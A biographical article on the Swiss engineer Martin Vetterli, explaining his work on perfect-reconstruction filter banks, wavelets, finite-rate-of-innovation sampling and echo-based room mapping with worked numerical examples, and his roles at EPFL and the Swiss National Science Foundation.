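# Martin Vetterli: signal-processing researcher and president of EPFL

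## Studies, Columbia and Berkeley: filter banks and wavelets, 1981–1995

Martin Vetterli, born in 1957, is a Swiss engineer who helped develop the mathematics that computers use to take sounds and images apart and put them back together. He is known for his research on filter banks, wavelets and sampling. He did most of his work on filter banks and wavelets before 1995, when he returned to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, after teaching at Columbia University and the University of California, Berkeley. He presided over the National Research Council of the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funds basic research with federal money, from 2013 to 2016, and was president of EPFL from 2017 to 2024.

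### Signals, frequencies, samples and filters

A signal is a quantity that varies over time or space, such as the air pressure at a microphone or the brightness along a line of an image. Most signals vary at several speeds at once. A bass note makes the pressure rise and fall perhaps 100 times a second and a whistle 2,000 times, and a recording of both contains the sum of the two. The number of these cycles per second is the frequency, measured in hertz. Practically any signal is a sum of oscillations that each have a single frequency, so an engineer can describe it by its frequencies as well as by its values.

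Sampling means recording a continuous signal at separate points so that a computer can store it and later rebuild it. Digital telephony traditionally takes 8,000 samples a second, which is enough to rebuild the original signal if it contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate, here 4,000 hertz. Frequencies above that limit make the samples ambiguous. At this rate, a 7,000-hertz tone produces the same numbers as a 1,000-hertz tone. Engineers call this aliasing, because a high frequency appears as a lower one.

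A digital filter turns one list of samples into another, in which each number is a weighted sum of neighbouring samples from the first. Weights of ½ and ½ give a low-pass filter, which averages two neighbours and so flattens fast changes while keeping slow ones. A high-pass filter can use the weights ½ and −½ to take half the difference between neighbours, which nearly removes slow changes and leaves the fast ones. Longer lists of weights separate slow changes from fast ones more sharply.

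### Zurich, Stanford, Lausanne

Vetterli comes from Solothurn and went to school in the canton of Neuchâtel, according to EPFL's *Biography of Martin Vetterli*. He earned a diploma in electrical engineering at ETH Zurich in 1981, a master's degree at Stanford in 1982 and a doctorate at EPFL in 1986. The author page of his later textbook, *Foundations of Signal Processing*, also lists work for Siemens and AT&T Bell Laboratories. His doctoral supervisor, Henri Nussbaumer, had written a book on fast algorithms and published a filter bank design in an IBM technical bulletin in 1981.

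Vetterli's thesis, *Analyse, synthèse et complexité de calcul de bancs de filtres numériques* (1986), deals with the analysis, design and computational complexity of digital filter banks. A filter bank uses one set of filters to split a signal into frequency bands and a matching set to put it back together. Its main use at the time was subband coding, which compresses a signal by giving each band only the bits it needs. Speech, for instance, has most of its energy at low frequencies, so a coder can encode the low band precisely and the high band roughly.

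### Why splitting a signal causes trouble

By itself, splitting a signal into two frequency bands doubles the data. One second of telephone speech is 8,000 samples, and the two filters produce 8,000 low-band samples and 8,000 high-band samples. Each band covers only half of the frequency range, so half of its samples should be enough. The coder therefore discards every second sample in each band, a step called subsampling.

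Subsampling causes aliasing. The list 1, −1, 1, −1 is the fastest oscillation that samples can represent. Keeping every second number leaves 1, 1, which looks like a constant. An ideal low-pass filter would remove the oscillation before subsampling, but a real filter with a limited number of weights lets some of it through, and what remains then looks like a low frequency. In a McGill University master's thesis, *Design of Filter Banks for Subband Coding Systems*, Alexandrou (1985) described two further faults that filter banks at the time generally introduced to some degree: amplitude distortion, which makes some frequencies too strong or too weak, and phase distortion, which delays some frequencies more than others.

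Perfect reconstruction is the property that a filter bank returns exactly the signal it was given, apart from a delay. Two equations express it. Let H₀ and H₁ be the low-pass and high-pass filters that split the signal, and F₀ and F₁ the filters that rebuild it. Each filter becomes a polynomial in z⁻¹, a symbol for a delay of one sample, so that the weights ½ and ½ become ½ + ½z⁻¹. Putting −z in place of z flips the sign of every second weight, which swaps low and high frequencies. The conditions are then:

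- Alias cancellation: H₀(−z)F₀(z) + H₁(−z)F₁(z) = 0
- No distortion: H₀(z)F₀(z) + H₁(z)F₁(z) = 2z⁻ᵈ

With alias cancellation, each band still contains aliasing, but the aliasing in the low band is equal and opposite to that in the high band, so it disappears when the two bands are added. The no-distortion condition makes the remainder an exact copy of the input, delayed by d samples, and the factor of 2 compensates for the discarded samples. Cancelling the aliasing is easy because the choice F₀(z) = H₁(−z) and F₁(z) = −H₀(−z), given in DSPRelated's *Critically Sampled Perfect Reconstruction*, works for any H₀ and H₁. It is harder to find good filters that also leave no distortion.

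The simplest case splits the samples 4, 6, 10, 12 into two pairs. The averages of the pairs are 5 and 11, and the half-differences, first minus second, are −1 and −1. Adding and subtracting these four numbers recovers the four original samples: 5 + (−1) = 4 and 5 − (−1) = 6, then 11 + (−1) = 10 and 11 − (−1) = 12.

That sum meets both conditions, as the second sample, 6, shows. Reconstruction from the low band alone gives 5, and from the high band alone gives 1. If the same filters had run without discarding samples, and the result had been scaled to match, the low band would have given ¼·4 + ½·6 + ¼·10 = 6.5 and the high band −¼·4 + ½·6 − ¼·10 = −0.5. These add up to 6, so there is no distortion. Subsampling changed the low band from 6.5 to 5 and the high band from −0.5 to 1, so their aliasing errors, −1.5 and +1.5, cancel.

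### The papers of 1984 to 1987

Averaging pairs separates frequencies only crudely, and a speech coder needs longer filters. In 1976, Alain Croisier, Daniel Esteban and Claude Galand of IBM had published the idea of letting the aliasing cancel. Their quadrature mirror filters make the high-pass filter a mirror image of the low-pass one, H₁(z) = H₀(−z). The no-distortion condition then becomes H₀(z)² − H₀(−z)² = 2z⁻ᵈ. The only finite-length filters that satisfy it have exactly two non-zero weights, so longer mirror filters can come close to perfect reconstruction but not achieve it.

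Vetterli accepted this limit in his first papers. In *Computationally Efficient QMF Filter Banks*, Nussbaumer and Vetterli (1984) sought to reduce the computation needed for a bank with many bands. They derived all the filters from a single low-pass prototype by shifting it in frequency, which lets the bands share most of the arithmetic through a fast Fourier transform. With eight bands, 8,000 samples a second and a prototype of 65 weights, the bank needed 67,000 multiplications and 171,000 additions a second, about half the usual load. In simulation, the overall response stayed flat to within 0.2 decibels and the main aliasing term was more than 40 decibels down, less than a hundredth of the amplitude. They called the reconstruction "near perfect".

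Vetterli's *Multi-dimensional subband coding* (1984) extended subband coding from sounds to images and other signals with more than one dimension. The simple way to split an image is to filter the rows and then the columns, which gives four bands with a quarter of the samples each. The paper covers both this separable case and filters that cannot be split into row and column steps. In both cases, the aliasing cancels automatically.

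In March 1984, Mark Smith and Thomas Barnwell presented a procedure for designing longer filters that allow exact reconstruction. They replaced the plain mirror image with a high-pass filter made by reversing the order of the low-pass weights and flipping every other sign, which leaves enough freedom to satisfy the no-distortion condition exactly. Others followed quickly. Booktopia's contents list for an anthology of early wavelet papers includes a 1985 paper on distortion-free two-band filters, Vetterli's "Filter banks allowing perfect reconstruction" from 1986, and P. P. Vaidyanathan's 1987 theory for any number of bands.

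Vetterli contributed a general test. His thesis and his 1987 article, *A theory of multirate filter banks*, treat a filter bank as a matrix. If the samples are grouped into pairs, splitting them into two bands means multiplying each pair by a two-by-two matrix. For averages and half-differences, the rows are (½, ½) and (½, −½). For longer filters, the entries are polynomials in z⁻¹. Rebuilding the signal means undoing the multiplication. Multiplying by the matrix's adjugate does this up to a common factor, the determinant, which acts on the whole signal as a single filter. Aliasing can therefore always be removed, though with some distortion.

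Removing the distortion as well means dividing by the determinant. If the determinant is a polynomial with several terms, the division needs filters with infinitely many weights, which may be unstable. If it is a single term, a constant times a delay, filters with finitely many weights rebuild the signal exactly. In the example, the determinant is −½ and the inverse matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which give the sum and difference that turned 5 and −1 back into 4 and 6.

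A transmultiplexer, used in telephone exchanges, merges several channels into one signal and later separates them, so it runs the two halves of a filter bank in the opposite order. Vetterli also used the matrices to show that the two devices are duals, with crosstalk between channels in a transmultiplexer corresponding to aliasing in a filter bank. The last chapter of the thesis gives a fast algorithm for Fourier and cosine transforms that matches the lowest known number of operations. It also presents two working versions of the algorithm, one of them a chip for a real-time video coder.

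Smith and Barnwell have the earlier claim to exact reconstruction with useful filters, and Vaidyanathan, who had discussed the subject with Vetterli at a conference in 1986, developed a practical design method for many bands. Vetterli's claim is to the criterion for when perfect reconstruction is possible. Mines Paris' *Perfect Reconstruction* attributes to him the theorem that characterises perfect-reconstruction filter banks.

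### Columbia and the case for symmetrical filters

Vetterli joined Columbia's Center for Telecommunications Research as a research scientist in 1986 and became an assistant professor in 1987, according to Columbia Electrical Engineering's *Prof. Martin Vetterli appointed President of the Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne* (2016). Shorter biographies leave out the first year. He was an associate professor by the time he left, and he co-directed the university's Image and Advanced Television Laboratory. He joined Berkeley in 1993 as an associate professor and later became a full professor. EPFL's English biography mentions only the full professorship, but the French version, *Biographie Martin Vetterli* (2022), lists both ranks, as do the dated curricula vitae in Academia Europaea's *Martin Vetterli* and SNSF's *CV Martin Vetterli*.

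At Columbia he turned towards images, where the exact filters of Smith and Barnwell have the drawback that they cannot be symmetrical if they have more than two weights. A symmetrical filter, whose weights read the same forwards and backwards, delays all frequencies equally, a property called linear phase. This keeps an edge in place, while an unsymmetrical filter shifts parts of the edge by different amounts. The Smith and Barnwell design rules out longer symmetrical filters because its rebuilding filters are time-reversed copies of its splitting filters. Longer symmetrical filters need rebuilding filters of a different shape.

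Vetterli worked on perfect reconstruction filter banks with Didier Le Gall. They presented a first version of the work, *Analysis and design of perfect reconstruction filter banks satisfying symmetry constraints*, at Princeton in March 1988. Their journal article, *Perfect reconstruction FIR filter banks* (1989), sorts the known exact schemes into classes and shows how they relate. A finite impulse response (FIR) filter has a finite number of weights. The article also gives new ways to factor the matrix of a filter bank into simple matrices that are each easy to invert, so the designer can adjust the numbers inside them and the reconstruction remains exact. Some of these products yield symmetrical filters.

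The best-known filter of this kind is the 5/3 filter, which the JPEG 2000 image standard uses for lossless compression. Its low-pass half has five weights (−⅛, ¼, ¾, ¼, −⅛) and its high-pass half has three (−½, 1, −½). It is usually credited to Le Gall and Ali Tabatabai, who published on short symmetrical filters for image coding in April 1988. Vetterli was working with Le Gall on the general theory of such filters in the same months but did not co-write that paper.

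In *Perfect Reconstruction Filter Banks for HDTV Representation and Coding*, Vetterli, Kovačević and LeGall (1990) saw two uses for splitting a high-definition television picture into bands. It helps compression, and it creates compatible subchannels, so that a lower-resolution receiver could use part of the signal. Jelena Kovačević was one of several doctoral students at Columbia who later became professors.

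### From filter banks to wavelets

A filter bank need not stop after one split. Take the averages 5 and 11 from the example and treat them as a new, shorter signal. Their average is 8 and their half-difference −3. The samples 4, 6, 10, 12 have now become 8, −3, −1, −1, and each of these numbers is the strength of a fixed pattern:

| Strength | Pattern | Contribution to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
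| −3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −3, −3, 3, 3 |
| −1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
| −1 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, −1, 1 |
| Sum | | 4, 6, 10, 12 |

The last three patterns have the same shape, a step up followed by a step down, at two widths and in different places. This shape is a wavelet, a short oscillating function whose shifted and stretched copies serve as building blocks for signals. The one in the table is named after the mathematician Alfréd Haar, who described it in 1910. So repeating the split on the low band is a wavelet decomposition. Each round produces half as many numbers as the one before, and they describe coarser features.

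Longer filters give other patterns, which should approach a continuous curve as the rounds continue. With many filters that reconstruct signals well, however, the limit is jagged or does not exist. Filters whose patterns converge to a reasonably smooth curve have an additional property, regularity, which coding engineers had seen no reason to require.

Stéphane Mallat, who came from computer vision, showed in the late 1980s that repeated filtering and subsampling computes the wavelet description of a signal, and placed the procedure in a mathematical theory of successive resolutions. Ingrid Daubechies (1988) constructed smooth wavelets of finite length whose copies carry no overlapping information. She drew on Mallat's algorithm, though it was not her starting point. Her filters satisfy the same equations as Smith and Barnwell's. The new and hard part was making them regular and proving that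 repeated filtering converges to a limit.

Vetterli and Cormac Herley, a doctoral student at Columbia, approached wavelets from engineering. At a conference in April 1990, they presented *Wavelets and filter banks* (Vetterli and Herley, 1990), which showed how to build wavelet systems from symmetrical filters, using a "biorthogonal" pair of function sets, one to take the signal apart and the other to rebuild it. The full treatment, *Wavelets and filter banks* (Vetterli and Herley, 1992), compares wavelets with the older short-time Fourier transform, which cuts a signal into equal stretches of time, and works out how wavelets, filter banks and analysis at several resolutions are related.

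The paper's main new result establishes when a given low-pass filter has a high-pass partner that completes a perfect reconstruction bank, and which filters can serve as that partner. Vetterli and Herley recognised in this a very old problem about whole numbers. If two whole numbers have no common factor, some multiple of one differs from some multiple of the other by exactly 1. For 3 and 5, 3·2 − 5·1 = 1, and repeatedly adding 5 to the 2 and 3 to the 1 gives all the larger solutions, such as 3·7 − 5·4 = 1. The same holds for polynomials. The low-pass filter's even-numbered weights form one polynomial and its odd-numbered weights form another. If these two polynomials have no common factor other than a delay, a partner exists, and a similar rule produces all the longer partners. A designer can search among them for filters that are both symmetrical and regular.

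Cohen, Daubechies and Feauveau (1992), in *Biorthogonal Bases of Compactly Supported Wavelets*, reached biorthogonal wavelets from the mathematical side in the same year. They proved under what conditions the two sets of functions can represent every signal in a stable way, which an algebraic recipe for filters cannot guarantee alone. The discovery is best regarded as shared, since they contributed the stability theory and Vetterli and Herley contributed the systematic account of complementary filters. Daubechies (1996), in *Where do wavelets come from?*, describes wavelets more broadly as a merging of ideas from many fields. Vetterli tells a similar story in a 2015 talk, *Wavelets and signal processing*, tracing them to two origins, speech and image processing and harmonic analysis. Although he did not invent wavelets, he was one of the people who made the work in each field understandable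 to researchers in the other, which was also the stated aim of a project he led at Columbia University, *Wavelet, Filter Banks and Multiresolution Signal Analysis*.

### Choosing the best split

Splitting only the low band at each stage suits smooth signals, but a photograph of woven cloth, which has a lot of regular fine texture, may compress better if the coder also splits a high band. Ronald Coifman and colleagues at Yale had proposed wavelet packets in 1990. With this method, the coder can split any band or leave it whole at every stage, which gives 458,330 possible arrangements for up to five rounds of two-way splitting.

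Kannan Ramchandran and Vetterli's *Best wavelet packet bases in a rate-distortion sense*, published in April 1993, gives an algorithm that finds the best arrangement of bands without trying them all. It gives every band a score D + λR, where D is the error that remains, R is the number of bits needed to store the band, and λ is the weight given to each bit. The algorithm starts with the fully split tree and works back from the smallest bands. At each junction, it compares the score of the unsplit band with the total for its two parts and keeps the option with the lower score. Five rounds of splitting require only 31 comparisons.

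Suppose a band takes 10 bits with an error of 40 if left whole, and 14 bits with an error of 24 if split. The coder chooses the option with the smaller total of error plus λ times the number of bits. At λ = 2 the totals are 60 and 52, so it splits the band. At λ = 6 they are 100 and 108, so it leaves the band whole. The coder adjusts λ until the number of bits for all bands fits the budget.

John R. Smith (1996), writing at Columbia, traces the pruning to earlier work by Coifman's group. That group had used entropy, a measure of how few numbers hold most of the signal. Ramchandran and Vetterli instead used a measure that counts both bits and errors. Smith points out in *Cost Functions* that this is closer to the purpose of compression. The measure takes a lot of computation, though, because the coder has to actually compress each band and then repeat the search for different values of λ.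 Later researchers therefore replaced these trials with estimates. Ramchandran and Vetterli's paper won an award from the engineers' association IEEE, as had the 1989 article with Le Gall.

### The book with Kovačević

*Wavelets and Subband Coding* (Vetterli and Kovačević, 1995), the textbook that brought this work together, appeared two years after Vetterli arrived at Berkeley. It presents wavelets and filter banks as one subject, in both continuous and discrete time. According to DSPRelated, it covers filter banks, wavelet construction, continuous wavelet and local Fourier transforms, fast algorithms, and signal compression. Many universities used the book for graduate courses, and it has been translated into Japanese. In 2007, after recovering the copyright from Prentice Hall, Vetterli and Kovačević put the full text online for free, under a licence that allows copying but not sale or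 alteration.

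## Professor at EPFL: sampling, networks and inventions, 1995–2012

According to EPFL, its then president, Jean-Claude Badoux, asked Vetterli in 1995 to return to Lausanne as a full professor and head the Audiovisual Communications Laboratory. Vetterli also led the Communication Systems Division from March 1996 to the end of 1997, where he set up a graduate programme and an annual research review. Academia Europaea lists him as an adjunct professor at Berkeley until 2008. His main theoretical result of these years extended sampling theory to signals that the classical theorem does not cover.

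### Signals outside the classical theorem

The classical sampling theorem, the rule behind the 8,000 samples a second of digital telephony, applies only to signals that have no frequencies above some limit. An idealised sharp pulse, called a Dirac pulse, lasts no time at all and contains every frequency at equal strength, so no sampling rate is high enough. An engineer can remove the high frequencies with a low-pass filter before sampling, but the standard formula then produces a smooth bump in place of the pulse.

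A train of K pulses that repeats with period τ is determined by the K times and K heights of its pulses, so it has 2K free parameters per period. In *Sampling Signals With Finite Rate of Innovation*, Vetterli, Marziliano and Blu (2002) called the number of free parameters per unit of time the rate of innovation. For the pulse train, it is 2K/τ. For a telephone signal limited to 4,000 hertz, it is 8,000 per second, the same as the classical sampling rate. They proved that sampling at or just above the rate of innovation is enough to reconstruct pulse trains and several related signals, even though their frequencies have no upper limit. Pina Marziliano was one of Vetterli's doctoral students, and Thierry Blu worked in EPFL's Biomedical Imaging Group.

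### How the annihilating filter works

A signal with a period of 1 is a sum of oscillations that complete a whole number of cycles in each period. The Fourier coefficient X[m] is a complex number that gives the strength and timing of the oscillation with m cycles. For a single pulse of height a at time t,

X[m] = a·uᵐ, with u = e^(−j2πt),

where j is the square root of −1. The number u behaves like a clock hand of length 1. It points to 1 when t is 0 and turns clockwise as t grows, reaching −j after a quarter of the period and −1 after half. Each coefficient is the previous one multiplied by u, so the ratio of two neighbouring coefficients gives the time of the pulse.

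For example, a pulse of height 2 at time 0.25 has the first two Fourier coefficients X[0] = 2 and X[1] = −2j. X[0] is the height, and the ratio X[1]/X[0] is −j, a quarter turn, which gives the time 0.25. Both coefficients can be computed from ordinary samples. A low-pass filter that keeps at most one cycle per period turns the pulse into the curve 2 + 4 sin(2πt), whose values at times 0, ⅓ and ⅔ are 2, 5.46 and −1.46. A discrete Fourier transform of these three values gives 2 and −2j again.

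With several pulses, the coefficients are a sum of several such sequences, so a single ratio is no longer enough. For one pulse, a filter with weights 1 and −u turns the coefficients into zeros, because X[m] − u·X[m−1] = 0. Applying one such filter for each pulse in turn removes all the sequences. For K pulses, these filters combine into a single annihilating filter with K + 1 weights, and its roots are the K values of u.

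Suppose a second pulse, of height 1 at time 0.5, joins the first. Recovery then takes four steps:

1. Filter the signal, sample it and compute the coefficients. Here X[−1] = −1 + 2j, X[0] = 3, X[1] = −1 − 2j and X[2] = −1. (A negative index stands for an oscillation that turns the other way.)
2. Find the filter weights 1, h₁ and h₂ that give zero. They must satisfy X[1] + h₁X[0] + h₂X[−1] = 0 and X[2] + h₁X[1] + h₂X[0] = 0, so h₁ = 1 + j and h₂ = j.
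3. Solve z² + h₁z + h₂ = 0. The roots are −j and −1, a quarter turn and a half turn, so the times are 0.25 and 0.5.
4. Find the heights from a₁ + a₂ = 3 and −j·a₁ − a₂ = −1 − 2j, which give 2 and 1.

Recovering K pulses requires 2K neighbouring coefficients. Blu, Dragotti and colleagues explain in *Sparse Sampling of Signal Innovations* (2008) that a low-pass filter keeps an odd number of frequencies, because it keeps zero and equal numbers of positive and negative frequencies. The minimum is therefore 2K + 1 samples per period, or three for one pulse and five for two. In a test with eight pulses and 32 samples per period, Vetterli and colleagues recovered the signal to the precision of the computer.

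The method also works for signals made of straight lines or other polynomial pieces. For example, the derivative of a staircase is a pulse at every step, so an engineer can recover the pulses and add them up to reconstruct the staircase.

Signals that never repeat need a local version of the method. Suppose a signal switches between 0 and 1, and a sensor records its average over each second. If the signal starts a second at 0, switches once and averages 0.3, the switch happened 0.7 seconds in. If it switches twice in that second, the average gives only the time between the switches. A sensor that instead applies triangular weights over two seconds can locate both switches, as long as no two-second interval contains more than two.

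Engineers had long used the annihilating filter, under the name of Prony's method, to find the frequencies of oscillations, and coding theorists used the same polynomial to locate transmission errors. Vetterli and his colleagues acknowledged both sources. Their contribution was to define a broad class of signals by its rate of innovation and to prove sampling theorems for it. The paper won an award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2006.

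### Noise, and the comparison with compressed sensing

The theorems assume perfect samples. *Estimating Signals with Finite Rate of Innovation from Noisy Samples* (2008) reports experiments in which a minuscule amount of noise upset the method when there were no extra samples. For example, two pulses of height 1 at times 0.25 and 0.26 have nearly the same coefficients as one pulse of height 2 at 0.255. The coefficients that five samples provide differ by at most about 0.2% between the two signals, so an error of that size can hide the second pulse.

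Maravić and Vetterli (2005) proposed more robust methods in *Sampling and Reconstruction of Signals With Finite Rate of Innovation*. Blu and colleagues then took more samples than the minimum, which gives more equations than unknown filter weights. With noise, no filter satisfies all the equations, so they chose the one with the smallest total squared error.

For stronger noise, Blu and colleagues first cleaned the data with a procedure named after the engineer James Cadzow. It arranges the coefficients in a matrix with the same number along each diagonal. Without noise, K pulses give a matrix of rank K, meaning that every row is a combination of K rows. Noise raises the rank. The procedure finds the nearest matrix of rank K, averages along the diagonals to restore the pattern, and repeats both steps. In one example, they estimated seven pulses from 71 samples, although the noise had almost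 a third of the signal's power. That is about five times as many samples as unknowns, so the minimum of 2K + 1 samples is better read as a mathematical limit than as a practical sampling rate.

Another obstacle is that the ideal low-pass filter is infinitely long, so no circuit can reproduce it. *Sampling Moments and Reconstructing Signals of Finite Rate of Innovation* (Dragotti, Vetterli and Blu, 2007) extended the theory to other filters, some of them short. The theory suits ultrasound imaging, where a known pulse returns from the body as a series of echoes with unknown times and strengths. For bursts of echoes separated by quiet periods, the design in *Innovation Rate Sampling of Pulse Streams with Application to Ultrasound Imaging* (2010) needs a sampling rate of 2.5 times the rate of innovation. With the earlier spline filters, that factor grows with the filter's length.

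Compressed sensing, which other researchers developed from about 2004, also uses the fact that many signals can be described by a few numbers. It usually treats a signal as a long list of values, most of them zero, and measures random combinations of them. An optimisation program then searches for the simplest list that fits the measurements. The finite-rate method instead takes evenly spaced samples, solves equations and finds roots. Its pulses can occur at any time, while standard compressed sensing places them on a fixed grid. Compressed sensing handles a wider range of signals and has stronger guarantees against noise, but it needs more measurements than the 2K + 1 of the noiseless theorem. *Compressive Sampling using Annihilating Filter-based Low-Rank Interpolation* (2015) combines the two approaches by measuring Fourier coefficients at random positions and using the low rank of the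 annihilating matrix to fill in the rest.

Research on these signals continues. *Robust online reconstruction of continuous-time signals from a lean spike train ensemble* (2024) describes a code that turns sound into the spikes of model neurons. On a large set of recordings, it typically kept the error to about 1% of the signal's power at a fifth of the classical sampling rate. *Practical Modulo Sampling* (2025) describes hardware built to apply the theory to modulo sampling, in which a converter folds out-of-range values back into its range. *Towards a Theory of Stable Super-Resolution* (2024) lists the resolution limit for signals with a finite rate of innovation, a basic question about noise, among the unsolved problems.

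### The shape of a room from its echoes

A room's response to a very short sound is, ideally, another train of pulses, one for each echo. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2013), in *Acoustic echoes reveal room shape*, used such echoes to work out where the walls are. Ivan Dokmanić, a doctoral student, designed the research with Vetterli and wrote the paper. It grew out of a two-dimensional exercise that Vetterli described as "cute" in xyHt's *Can You Hear the Shape of a Room?*

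An echo from a flat wall arrives as if it came from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind the wall. Its travel time, multiplied by the speed of sound, is the distance from the microphone to that image. The distances from several microphones give the image's position, and the wall lies halfway between the image and the loudspeaker. But the recordings don't show which wall produced each echo. One microphone may receive the echo from the east wall before the one from the south wall, while another receives them in the opposite order, and some peaks in the recordings don't come from walls.

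The solution relies on a table of squared distances between the microphones. With five microphones, the table has five rows and columns. The algorithm picks one echo from each microphone and adds the five corresponding squared distances as a sixth row and column. For points in three-dimensional space, the rank of such a table never exceeds five. Echoes from the same wall therefore keep the rank at five, while a wrong combination almost always raises it to six. Because real measurements contain errors, the algorithm scores how close each table is to one that points in space could produce, instead of testing the rank exactly.

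Dokmanić and colleagues also proved that the first echoes from the walls almost surely fit only one room if at least four microphones are placed at random where they receive all those echoes. The proof covers convex rooms with flat walls.

They tested the method in an EPFL lecture room with two glass walls and two of gypsum board, replacing one wall with a movable wall of tables. They used five unmatched microphones and measured the distances between them with a tape measure. With a loudspeaker that radiated in all directions, the algorithm found all six surfaces. In a second test, they placed a directional loudspeaker against one wall, and the algorithm found the other five surfaces. It estimated the ceiling height at 2.70 and 2.71 metres, compared with a true height of 2.69. The horizontal lengths were within 7 centimetres of the true values, and the angles were within about 1.2 degrees.

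The entrance to Lausanne cathedral was a harder test, with columns, statues and a domed ceiling about 9 metres high. The algorithm correctly grouped the echoes from three glass walls and the floor. It did not recover the whole shape, which the theory does not cover, but the partial result suggests that the method can still be useful in cluttered spaces.

### The mobile communications centre

In 2001 Vetterli founded a national research centre for mobile information and communication systems, known as MICS, which studied networks of wireless devices that organise themselves without fixed base stations. The proposal for the centre was a joint effort, and *Terminodes* (Hubaux, 1999) had already set out a ten-year research agenda on behalf of EPFL's Communication Systems Division. Vetterli was the centre's first director, until the end of 2004, and Karl Aberer then directed it until it closed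 in 2012.

SNSF's *NCCR MICS* puts total spending on the centre at CHF 106 million, of which the foundation paid 38 million. EPFL and the other participants supplied most of the rest. The centre produced more than 1,700 publications, 154 doctoral theses and 16 start-ups, which created about 60 jobs. EPFL's *MICS* (2012) describes how the research began with theory and later moved towards working systems, including wireless sensors for water management, pollution mapping and parking.

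In *On The Capacity Of Wireless Networks* (2002), Michael Gastpar and Vetterli studied how much information a wireless network can carry from one sender to one receiver when all the other devices help pass the message on. Earlier work had assumed that devices communicate only over separate one-to-one links, but Gastpar and Vetterli let them combine signals in any way. They constructed codes that achieve a certain rate and calculated an upper limit from the narrowest bottleneck between sender and receiver. The rate and the limit converge as the network grows, which proves that capacity rises like the logarithm of the number of devices. For large networks, going from 10,000 devices to 100 million would therefore roughly double the capacity.

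Each added helper thus increases capacity, but by less than the one before. The result does not cover the case where many pairs communicate at once. In 2007 Ayfer Özgür, Olivier Lévêque and David Tse showed that if devices cooperate in stages, total capacity can grow in proportion to their number. The SNSF's *Most important publications* lists 25 from the centre, including this paper and three that Vetterli co-wrote. Among those three are a guide to installing wireless sensor networks and a study that used wireless weather stations to explain stream flow in an Alpine valley.

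### Reproducible research

Vetterli also argued that engineers should publish the material behind their results. Vandewalle, Kovačević and Vetterli (2009), in *Reproducible Research in Signal Processing*, call work reproducible if its authors provide everything an independent researcher needs to obtain the same results, including text, data and code. Their scale runs from 0, for results nobody else can reproduce, to 5, for results that take at most 15 minutes to reproduce with free, standard tools. The idea came from earlier advocates such as the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, whom the three researchers credit with the term.

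To see how common the practice was, they asked two or three reviewers to assess each of the 134 papers that *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* published in 2004. The average scores, as percentages, were:

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm described in enough detail | 84% |
| Exact parameter values given | 71% |
| Data available online | 33% |
| Code available online | 9% |

The reviewers gave their impressions without running the algorithms, so the first two figures may be too generous. People often notice missing details only when they try to write the program. Vandewalle and colleagues gave one of their own papers as an example. It omitted some settings, and they no longer knew which of several versions of the code had produced the published images.

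They also expected reproducible papers to attract more citations, but they had only indirect evidence, from studies of free online access and shared data. Vetterli followed the practice in the room-echo project, whose code was put online, and later took up open access as a matter of research policy.

### Teaching, patents and companies

*Signal Processing for Communications* (2008), which he wrote with Paolo Prandoni, is also free online, as is *Foundations of Signal Processing* (2014), written with Jelena Kovačević and Vivek Goyal. In February 2013 he and Prandoni launched a ten-week course on digital signal processing on Coursera. EPFL credits him with supervising more than 75 doctoral theses in Switzerland and the United States. Marziliano, Gastpar, Dokmanić, Irena Maravić, Pier Luigi Dragotti and Patrick Vandewalle all took their doctorates with him at EPFL, and much of the work described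 above came out of his supervision.

Vetterli held seven patents in 2002 and about fifty by the time the government chose him as EPFL's president in 2016. Some led to new companies, and buyers of others included the chip makers Qualcomm and Rambus. He co-founded Dartfish, a video special effects company, in 1998 and was its chief scientist for ten years, according to Startupticker. Other spin-offs from his laboratory include the audio company Illusonic and Artmyn, which makes digital scans of works of art.

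### Vice president and dean

In October 2004 Vetterli joined the management team of Patrick Aebischer, EPFL's president since 2000. He was vice president for international relations and then for institutional affairs, until February 2011. Academia Europaea lists his responsibilities as international affairs, campus-wide computing and information systems, the school of management and special projects. From March 2011 to December 2012 he was dean of the School of Computer and Communication Sciences, which housed his own laboratory, and he continued to run the laboratory while dean. The mobile communications centre had helped to shape the school's undergraduate and graduate teaching.

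## Research funding and the first term as president, 2013–2020

Vetterli gave up the deanship at the end of 2012 to become president of the National Research Council of the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF). The post was half-time, and he spent the other half on research at EPFL.

### What the Research Council decides

The Executive Committee of the Swiss National Science Foundation's (SNSF) Foundation Council elected Vetterli president of the Research Council on 2 March 2012, according to the SNSF's *Martin Vetterli is the new president of the Research Council* (2012). He succeeded Dieter Imboden, who had held the post for eight years. The committee elects the president for four years, based on a report from a nomination commission that advertises the post and interviews candidates. The Research Council evaluates the several thousand applications that researchers submit to the SNSF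 each year and decides which to fund. In 2013 the foundation awarded CHF 819 million, about half of it through its main scheme, which funds individual projects.

The president cannot set policy alone. The Executive Committee also elects the other members of the council's eight-person Presiding Board, and the government makes the final decision on some large programmes. In the round that ended in 2013, researchers proposed 63 new national research centres of the kind Vetterli had once directed. After expert reviews, the SNSF recommended ten, and the federal department responsible for research chose eight of them.

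The foundation cannot tell universities what to do. In an interview for the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Annual Report 2013*, Vetterli said that it could only "point the way" through the projects and careers it funds. He spent much of his first year explaining this work to politicians, researchers and the public, in about 35 presentations.

### Young researchers and open access

Vetterli named young researchers as his main concern. The SNSF's action plan for 2013–2016 had the same priority, and because the plan started when he did, others must have prepared at least part of it. The foundation introduced several measures in his first year or so:

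- In July 2013 it awarded the first Doc.CH grants, which let doctoral students in the humanities and social sciences choose their own topic. It approved 27 of 96 applications.
- From June 2013, postdoctoral researchers with family commitments could reduce their hours and hire someone to help with their project. The SNSF paid for an extra 20% of a post.
- From January 2014, doctoral students in SNSF projects earned about 7% more and could reserve at least 60% of a full-time post for their thesis.

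The SNSF World Network, Vetterli's own project, opened on LinkedIn in October 2013 for current and former grant holders and soon had 2,000 members. He wanted the foundation to keep in touch with people who had left Switzerland, partly so that universities with a chair to fill could find them. He also argued for the tenure track, a system common in the United States in which assistant professors can earn a permanent post by meeting strict but clear requirements. When the SNSF reviewed its career grants in 2014, it adopted the aim of helping to create tenure-track posts.

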